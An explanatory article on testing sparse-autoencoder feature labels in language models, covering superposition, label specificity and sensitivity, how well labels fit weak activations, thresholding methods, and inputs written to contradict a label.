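# Testing interpretability features with weak activations and adversarial inputs

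## What a feature is and what its label claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. One of its most common methods splits the network's internal activity into a very large number of units called features and gives each a short label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". The label usually comes from reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Those passages are a tiny, unusual sample of the text that activates the feature, so a label can fit all of them and still be wrong about the rest. Researchers therefore also check labels against the feature's weakest activations, inputs written or searched for to provoke a wrong response, and inputs that should activate the feature but don't.

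*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into components, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. A feature's label is a hypothesis formed in the second step. If the label fails a test, the label or the decomposition may need to change.

### From text to directions

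A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers that add to it, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call the vector at each token, as the layers update it, the residual stream. By the middle of the model, the vector at the word "bridge" carries information about the sentence leading up to it as well as about the word itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The layers contain blocks of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the vector.

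Interpreting neurons one at a time fails in most cases. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example from image recognition is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

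The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that networks represent more properties of their input than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of vectors. Word vectors were already known to have meaningful directions. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The drawback of using these directions is interference. When one property is strongly present, the network's vector also points slightly along the directions of others that are absent. If each property is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

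*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how two numbers can carry three properties. Each property is assigned a direction of length 1 in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first property is present, with strength *t*, reading the vector along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct values for all three properties. But if all three properties are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no property is present.

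Crowding makes the false readings harder to remove. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so a property at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A ReLU does not remove this false reading, because it is positive. Subtracting a threshold first removes it but also shrinks the true readings. This interference is one reason to expect a feature to respond weakly to things its label does not mention.

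A neuron in a network with superposition contributes to many directions, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated properties. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding one does not prove that a network uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that toy models establish superposition as a possible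 cause of polysemantic neurons, but that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained model it explains.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find directions that might carry meaning, researchers train a small two-layer network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on the internal vectors of a finished model. The first layer, the encoder, turns the model's vector at one token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second layer, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is one feature. (Some researchers call it a "latent", because "feature" can also mean the property of the input that the entry is supposed to track.) A feature is thus a component of the SAE, distinct from the human concept that its label names, and experiments are needed to test whether the two match.

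Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the formulas for SAEs that they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's vector at one token. The encoder computes, for each feature $i$,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

and the decoder adds up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's number:

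$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The dot product in the encoder measures how far the vector points in the way that feature $i$ looks for, and a negative bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ acts as a threshold. With a bias of −2.5, a dot product of 3.2 gives 0.7, and a dot product of 2.4 gives zero. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

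$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature activations and so pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The penalty multiplies each activation $f_i$ by the length of its decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making $f_i$ tiny and the decoder vector very long.

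The product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$ is the feature's activation on that token. This number is zero or positive, and the feature "fires" on the token when the number is above zero. Because $\mathbf{x}$ contains information from earlier tokens, a feature can fire on "the" in one sentence but not in the next.

An SAE's training loss doesn't refer to concepts or words. Training keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct the model's vectors with few features active, and it will produce features whether or not the model's representations have the form that the theory of superposition assumes. The features also don't capture everything in the vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

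In each of these SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, so the average feature in the smallest SAE, which has 1,048,576 features, fired on less than one token in 3,500. In the largest SAE, the rate was less than one in 110,000, or one in 39,000 excluding the 65 percent of features that were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. A plot of one feature's activations over a large body of text therefore has a huge spike at zero and a thin tail, in which small values usually far outnumber large ones.

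### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a researcher runs a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, records the feature's activation on every token, and sorts the passages by the highest activation in each. A person then reads the top-ranked passages and writes down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they display from the top 20 passages.

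People cannot label millions of features by hand. Machine-written labels started with single neurons, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of this method for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

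Methods differ in what they show the labelling model, which can affect the label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes stored examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, ranks them by peak activation and keeps at most 12. It cuts each example down to 18 tokens on either side of the peak and marks the stretches where activation is at least 60 percent of the peak, leaving weaker activations unmarked. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks every token with an activation above zero and shows the labelling model ten documents on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. Its prompt also includes an instruction to read the words before the marked tokens, since the feature may be responding to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent that proposes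 rival labels and tests them on prompts it writes itself. In the paper's experiments, this improved on labels written in one pass.

However a feature is labelled, the label depends on the sample. A feature that fires on one token in 3,500 fires about 2,860 times in 10 million tokens, so the 20 strongest firings are only 0.7 percent of the total. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a feature for which Neuronpedia stored 45 examples, dominated by the English word "the". When the experimenters fed the model its whole vocabulary in short template sentences, 22 tokens made the feature fire, and none of them appeared in the 45 examples. Together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens pointed to a pattern of expressions for location, which a labeller could not have found from the stored examples alone.

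The top-ranked examples can also make a feature look more coherent than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a text classifier in which one feature fires most strongly on "bombs" and "weapons", but also fires more weakly on "troops", "threat" and "states". People are also good at finding themes. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that the label describes anything the network has learned.

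### Two claims in one label

Read strictly, the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" makes a claim in each direction. One is that when the feature fires, the text is about the bridge. The other is that when the text is about the bridge, the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues call the first specificity and the second sensitivity, and later work on SAEs has mostly kept the names. As conditional probabilities:

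- specificity = P(concept present | feature fires)
- sensitivity = P(feature fires | concept present)

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, combine the two into the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that its description picks out. Their formal version shows how much a short label leaves open. The description "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other phrases, so any test can only check a finite sample. The description is also ambiguous, because "between" may or may not include the years at either end.

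Counting a feature's misses is also difficult, because features fire on individual tokens and concepts often span several. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single Arabic letter often takes up two tokens, and their Arabic-script feature typically fires only on the second. The feature then misses half of the letter's tokens even though it detects the letter. Researchers have to specify whether the concept must be present in the token itself or somewhere in the surrounding passage.

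Once the unit is fixed, every token falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the feature fires and whether the concept is present. In a hypothetical sample of 10 million tokens, 100 carry the concept. The feature fires on 90 of those 100. It also fires wrongly on about 200 of the remaining tokens, or one in every 50,000.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 200 |
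| Feature is silent | 10 | 9,999,700 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity depends on the definition. In statistics and medicine, it is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*). Here that is 9,999,700 out of 9,999,900, or 99.998 percent, which makes the feature look almost perfect. Interpretability researchers instead use the word for the share of firings that fit the label, which is 90 out of 290, or 31 percent. Statisticians call this precision or positive predictive value.

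Both figures are correct. They differ so widely because the concept is rare, and the formula for precision makes the dependence explicit. If *s* is the sensitivity, *p* the share of tokens that carry the concept and *r* the rate of false firing on the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + r\,(1-p)}$$

If the feature's behaviour stayed the same, precision would rise to 82 percent with the concept ten times as common and fall to about 4 percent with it ten times as rare. To reach 90 percent in the original sample, the feature could fire falsely only 10 times, or once per million tokens. Most concepts that people look for in language models are rare in ordinary text (Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens for Bricken and colleagues' model), so a feature needs a very low rate of false firing before its label fits most of its firings.

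By the same arithmetic, random checks are nearly useless for finding false firings. Someone who tested the feature on 1,000 random tokens without the concept would expect only 0.02 false firings on average. Finding these errors requires another method, such as sampling from the feature's firings or writing inputs likely to cause a false one.

The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues report "precision" and "recall", treating the description as the prediction and the neuron's behaviour as the truth. Their precision is how often the neuron fires on strings that fit the description, which is sensitivity as defined above. Their recall is how often the strings the neuron fires on fit the description, which is specificity.

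Both numbers also depend on the cutoff for counting a firing. Zero is the natural choice, but a user could ignore every activation below some higher value. Medical tests involve the same choice. Monaghan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer measure where raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced the share of cancers caught from 99.6 to 72 percent and increased the share of healthy men correctly cleared from 3 to 57 percent. Raising a feature's cutoff can only lower its sensitivity, but the remaining firings usually fit the label better.

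Top-activating examples provide little evidence about either claim. The feature fires on all of them, so they cannot include cases where the concept is present but the feature does not fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) illustrate this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* with a feature for harmful requests: reading the requests on which it fires does not show how many it misses. Top-activating examples also leave out weak activations, where labels tend to fit worst. Tian and colleagues add that a miss can have two causes. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation to something in the model, so if it does not fire on a harmful request, either the label is too broad or the SAE learned a poor feature. By contrast, a neuron is part of the model, so if its behaviour does not match its description, the description is wrong.

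### The claim about effects

People often read a third claim into a label, that changing the feature will change the concept in the model's output. Neither specificity nor sensitivity supports this claim, because both describe what the feature responds to, and a model can carry information at one layer that later layers never use. Even if a feature labelled "deception" fires on text about deception, turning it down may not make the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences, and a description of when it fires would not show which.

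Evidence about a feature's effects comes from interventions, in which an experimenter changes its activation and observes the model's output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They concluded that it responds to a broad range of errors in code, but said that showing an effect on behaviour would need different experiments. They then set the feature to three times its maximum activation on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

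Other labels have failed this kind of test. Huang and colleagues took high-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 neurons, and swapped a neuron's value between prompts to see whether the answer changed accordingly. For a neuron labelled as tracking years, they might run "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's value from a prompt about a different year. They found little or no sign that the neurons controlled the concepts GPT-4 had described. However, they tested single neurons, not SAE features, and a concept spread over many neurons could easily survive a change to one of them.

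A successful intervention does not test the first two claims. Templeton and colleagues forced their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation in their data, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence about what the direction does when the model is pushed hard along it. But they imposed this activation on prompts where the feature was otherwise inactive, so the result does not show which texts activate it weakly.

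## How well a label holds from the strongest firings to the weakest

A feature's top-ranked passages depend on the text the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker token to each sentence, and the researchers represented the whole sentence by the last layer's vector at that marker, a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and ranked the sentences by its value.

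For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these sources could have written a confident label that failed on the other two.

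Many other neurons behaved the same way. Pairs of annotators read groups of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups of top examples for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random groups. But the pattern changed with the source of the sentences, and the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

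Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. The four sources occupy separate regions, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. Top examples are also unusual sentences. Among the Quora questions, the 1 percent farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists.

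The researchers also looked beyond the highest activations. They split each source into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single source, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily through all five groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs did so in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some neurons have a stable relationship with particular words, but most of the relationships found in one source disappear in another.

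These were raw neurons in a model from 2018, not SAE features. The result is still a reason to check an SAE feature's label on varied text and on more than the strongest firings.

### Testing a label band by band

To see how well a label fits across a feature's whole range, a researcher can:

1. Run a large and varied sample of text through the model and the SAE, and keep every token on which the feature's activation is above zero.
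2. Sort these tokens by activation and divide them into bands.
3. Draw a random sample from each band, with the surrounding text.
4. Judge every sampled passage against the label.
5. Calculate the share that fits in each band, which is the label's specificity at that strength.

The bands can cover equal ranges of activation or contain equal numbers of firings. Weak firings usually far outnumber strong ones, so if each band holds a tenth of the firings (a decile), most of the deciles may lie near the bottom of the range, while bands of equal width may contain very few firings at the top. A plain average across deciles gives the label's overall specificity. If the bands are equally wide, the researcher has to weight each one by the number of firings in it, because otherwise rare strong firings would have too much influence on the average.

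The judge can be a computer program, a person or a language model. Any mistake by the judge looks like a mistake in the label, so the best-understood results come from concepts that a program can detect.

### What researchers found in the lower bands

Bricken and colleagues used a program to test their Arabic-script feature. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic script in its own blocks, which makes the concept easy to define. For each string *s*, the program estimated

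$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

This score is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script made up 81 percent of all the tokens on which the feature fired, 25 percent of those where it was barely active, and 98 percent of those where its activation was above 5. If the shares at intermediate activations lie between 25 and 98 percent, at most about 23 percent of the firings can come from activation levels where the share is as low as 25 percent. Any more would pull the overall share below 81 percent.

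Of the weakest firings, 25 percent were on Arabic script, which is about 190 times its share of the training data, so even these firings were informative. A label can therefore be wrong about most of a feature's weak firings even though those firings are good evidence for the concept.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point. Its SAE had a matching Arabic feature (the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91) that was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the first feature's weak misfires therefore seem to be accidents of training.

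Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature shows how errors in a test can make a feature look less specific than it is. All ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA sequences, while many weaker firings failed the program's test for DNA. But the program missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or gaps, which also activated the feature, so the true specificity at weak activations was probably higher than measured. Bricken and colleagues chose these features because a program could check them, and said that most of the features they found, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be difficult to define this way.

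For the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues replaced the program with a language model. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, about 1,000 activations of each feature and asked for a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to text away from the highlighted token |
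| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. They applied the test to four features with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations all fitted their labels well, and the fit declined as activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired most strongly on references to the bridge and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

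If a feature labeled "the Golden Gate Bridge" fires weakly on another San Francisco landmark, a judge limited to yes or no would count that as a miss, while the rubric allows a score of 1 or 2. Changing the label to "San Francisco landmarks" would turn the miss into a hit, but it would wrongly suggest that the feature responds to all the landmarks alike. It is more accurate to say that the feature fires strongly on the bridge and weakly on things associated with it.

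The same decline appears in features that track a pattern instead of a topic. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier tokens. One feature in a two-layer model predicts the word "board" by induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again, the feature fires on the second "black".

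Another possible label is "the next word is board". To rule it out, the researchers wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails along "a chalk", after which the model confidently predicts "board". The feature did not fire until they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

The researchers then wrote a program to detect the induction pattern and compared its results with the feature's activations. The label fitted well except at the weakest activations, where there were many false firings. The program also found 68 cases in a million tokens where the pattern was present but the feature did not fire. The researchers read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible continuation in any of them.

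Kissane and colleagues also measured how much each earlier token contributed to a feature's activation, which does not require anyone to judge meaning. For a feature labelled as firing in questions that start with "Which", earlier occurrences of "Which" explained just over half of the variation in activation. Among activations above 2, they explained more than 95 percent. For the "board" feature, earlier "board" tokens explained over 99.9 percent of the variation among activations above 5. The strong and weak firings of these features therefore differ in their causes as well as in how well they fit a label.

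All these studies examine features picked for having clear labels. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead compared whole layers of two language models with SAEs trained on them. They used five datasets whose texts or words people had already sorted into classes, such as topics of news stories. For each neuron or feature, they estimated the distribution of its activations in every class and then measured how far apart the distributions were. With *k* classes, distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and $M$ as their average, the score is

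$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A score of 0 means that the unit behaves identically in every class, and 1 means that its activations never overlap between classes. Suppose there are two classes, and a feature fires weakly on every example of one and is evenly split between weak and strong firings on the other. Its score is about 0.56. A strong firing then identifies the class for certain, and a weak one leaves it in doubt.

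On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scored 0.405 on average. An SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.621, and one with about 65,000 averaged 0.680. The SAEs also scored higher than the neurons on the other four datasets, with the smallest gain on text sorted by emotion. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because a unit gets a perfect score if all its activations come from one class, and a feature that rarely fires can do this by chance.

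Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38 percent of the neurons were on all four lists, and about 18 percent of the features in the smaller SAE still were.

They also tried to make the model worse at recognizing one class without harming the others. Switching off the relevant features completely was the least selective method in most of their comparisons. Suppressing a feature only when its activation was typical of the target class worked better. How strongly a feature activates therefore carries information about which concept is present, and a label that names only one concept omits this information.

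### Why weak firings fit less well

Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations, each of which predicts something different about the text where a weak firing misses the label.

Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. If so, the label should fail on text where the concept was a reasonable guess. Or the feature might respond to a range of related ideas and fire most strongly on the labelled one. The landmarks near the Golden Gate Bridge fit this second explanation. The through-holes may fit it too, if the transit feature tracks something like a route from one place to another.

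The SAE could also be the cause. The "board" feature comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Kissane and colleagues expect that model to represent many more properties than the SAE has features. The SAE then has to reconstruct a property that has no feature of its own by combining features that stand for other things, so those features fire on text that has little to do with their labels.

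Interference inside the language model, like the false readings in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, would have a similar effect. These misses could be on entirely unrelated topics, and they should occur when a neighbouring property is strongly present. Comparing the Arabic features from two training runs doesn't separate these two explanations, because the runs differed in both the language model and the SAE.

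Finally, the label might be slightly wrong in a way that doesn't show in the top examples. Paulo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that labels written from the whole range of activations predicted a feature's firings significantly better than labels written from top examples alone. Recent work often samples from the whole range. For instance, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and *DECODE* (2026) also spreads its examples over the range of strengths.

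Showing the labelling model weak examples can also make a label vaguer. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that fires inside docstrings, the explanatory text in Python code, throughout the top seven deciles of its range. Below that, it fires on many kinds of text. The labelling model received examples from every decile and produced a label that begins "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes". A person who read only the upper deciles could have written a more specific label, but it would have been wrong about the lower ones.

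Removing the label from the test helps show whether weak firings have anything in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked judges to pick out an intruder from five short passages. Four passages came from the same decile of a feature's activations, and the intruder did not activate the feature. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. The two researchers were the human judges for 56 features of a small language model. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time on the highest deciles.

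Accuracy was lower on weak firings but stayed well above chance. In tests with language models as judges, it fell by up to 20 points from the top decile to the bottom. For the most interpretable features, accuracy was above 75 percent even in the lowest deciles. At least for those features, weak firings are therefore more than noise, and a label that fails on them may be missing something a reader can recognise.

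Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model acting as judge, found a weak passage among four strong ones 51 percent of the time, but a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing. These results do not fit a feature that detects one concept with randomly varying strength, because the intruder would then be impossible to spot. They also do not fit a feature whose strength measures the degree of some property, because distant deciles would then be easy to tell apart in either direction. A natural reading is that strong firings resemble one another while weak ones are a mixture, so a strong passage does not look out of place among weak ones.

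### Can weak activations be ignored?

Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about low specificity in weak activations. Between them, they, Bricken and colleagues, and Kissane and colleagues argue that strong activations influence the model's output most, that weak ones make up little of a feature's total activation, and that a threshold can remove the weak ones with little loss.

The claim about influence is well founded for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They acknowledge that for larger models the claim rests on conjecture and rough arguments, except for very small activations, whose effects must shrink towards zero. Kissane and colleagues provide some direct evidence from their two-layer model. When they removed the "board" feature everywhere it fired in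 10 million tokens, 82 percent of the damage to the model's predictions occurred where "board" was the correct next word.

For some uses, the share of firings that fit the label matters however little each one affects the model's output. If a company flags each conversation in which a feature labelled "deception" fires, a false alarm at an activation of 0.05 takes as much of a reviewer's time as one at 0.8.

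The share of a feature's total activation that comes from weak firings depends on how many firings are weak and how strong each firing is. For example, a hypothetical feature fires 1,000 times. In 900 of these firings, the activation is 0.05 of the feature's maximum, and 20 percent of them fit the label. In the other 100, the activation is 0.8 of the maximum, and 95 percent fit.

| | Firings | Firings that fit | Total activation | Activation that fits |
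|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.05) | 900 | 180 | 45 | 9 |
| Strong (0.8) | 100 | 95 | 80 | 76 |
| All | 1,000 | 275 | 125 | 85 |

The label fits 27.5 percent of the firings by count, but 68 percent (85 out of 125) when each firing is weighted by its activation. The same feature could therefore look poor or fairly good, depending on which figure a researcher reports. The weak firings are individually small, but there are enough of them to account for 45 of the 125 units of activation, or 36 percent.

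Bricken et al. and Kissane et al. both plotted activation-weighted distributions for their features. Most of the activation came from text that fitted the label, whereas an unweighted plot shows a long run of misfires. These features were chosen for having clear labels, so the plots do not show how much of a typical feature's activation would fit its label.

Giving more weight to strong firings usually improves a single feature's score, but giving more weight to the features that contribute the most activation can lower the score of the SAE as a whole. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured what share of an SAE's total activation each feature contributes on an average input. Across the SAEs evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features each, the ten most frequently firing features contributed a median of 7.8 percent. The features with the largest shares were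 systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another.

### Removing weak activations with a threshold

The simplest remedy is to set every activation below some cutoff to zero. Templeton and colleagues report that this can improve specificity for weak activations without increasing reconstruction error much.

The example above helps explain why. Reconstruction error is squared, so removing one firing adds roughly the square of its activation to the error, if the rest of the error is unrelated to the feature's direction. The squared activations of the 900 weak firings sum to 2.25, compared with 64 for the 100 strong ones. The weak firings make up 90 percent of the firings and 36 percent of the activation, but only about 3 percent of the squared total. Discarding most of a feature's firings can therefore change reconstruction error only slightly.

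Discarding firings below a cutoff anywhere between 0.05 and 0.8 raises the feature's specificity from 27.5 to 95 percent, but it also removes 180 of the 275 firings that fit the label. Someone looking for clear examples of a concept would probably accept that loss, but someone trying to catch every instance might not.

Researchers can also build the cutoff into the SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why an ordinary ReLU handles weak false readings badly. Its threshold sets both whether the feature fires and the point from which the activation is measured. Suppose that true readings of a property are 1.5 and 3, and that false readings reach as high as 1. With a threshold of zero, the true readings are correct, but the feature also fires on the false ones. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false firings but shrinks the true readings to 0.5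 and 2. Multiplying by 1.5 would restore the larger reading to 3 but raise the smaller one only to 0.75.

A JumpReLU separates the two jobs. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With θ = 1, the false readings become zero and the true ones stay at 1.5 and 3. Training sets a separate θ for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with this function reconstructed the model's vectors at least about as well as the best alternatives at the same sparsity.

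It is harder to say whether JumpReLU makes features easier to label. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared random features from JumpReLU SAEs with features from two other designs, Gated and TopK, and found them similarly interpretable. But both of those designs also separate whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires (a TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token), so the comparison does not show how much any of the three improves on a plain ReLU. The SAEs that Fereidouni and colleagues tested also used JumpReLU, and about 18 percent of their most active features were still shared across four parts of speech.

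Researchers can also apply a cutoff after training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that training a ReLU SAE with a light sparsity penalty and then applying a cutoff is sometimes more efficient than training it with a heavier penalty. For TopK SAEs, a fixed cutoff matched the TopK rule when it left fewer features active than in training, and did worse otherwise.

Quirke and colleagues removed differences in activation strength altogether. They trained binary SAEs, in which every activation is either 0 or 1, and binary transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. A binary feature has no weak firings that could include unrelated material. However, the binary versions had worse reconstruction than non-binary ones, and they harmed the language model's predictions more when substituted for the original component.

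The researchers had Llama 3.1 write labels for 400 features and then use them to predict which passages would activate each feature. The binary transcoders scored at least as well as the ordinary ones when every feature counted equally, but often scored worse when features were weighted by how often they fired. The binary transcoders had more features that fired extremely often, and these tended to have low scores. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern that the researchers could find, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10 percent.

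Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw a milder form of this. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features that fired on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and those features tended to be less interpretable. But an SAE with about 131,000 features had fewer than 80 of them.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information an ordinary SAE stores in weak activations moves into these very frequent features when weak activations are unavailable. They did not trace this movement in their experiments, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, eliminating weak activations gives most features cleaner labels but also creates a few features that fire constantly and have no usable label.

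## Testing a label with inputs written to contradict it

Random samples from every band of a feature's activations can still miss failures that are rare in ordinary text. Suppose one firing in a thousand, spread evenly across the bands, is on a word unrelated to the label. A tester who reads 200 passages, 20 from each decile, has an 82 percent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never seeing that word.

Misses can be even harder to find. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". OpenAI's 2023 method could score a label on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.05 percent chance of including one. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on one of the two years it names.

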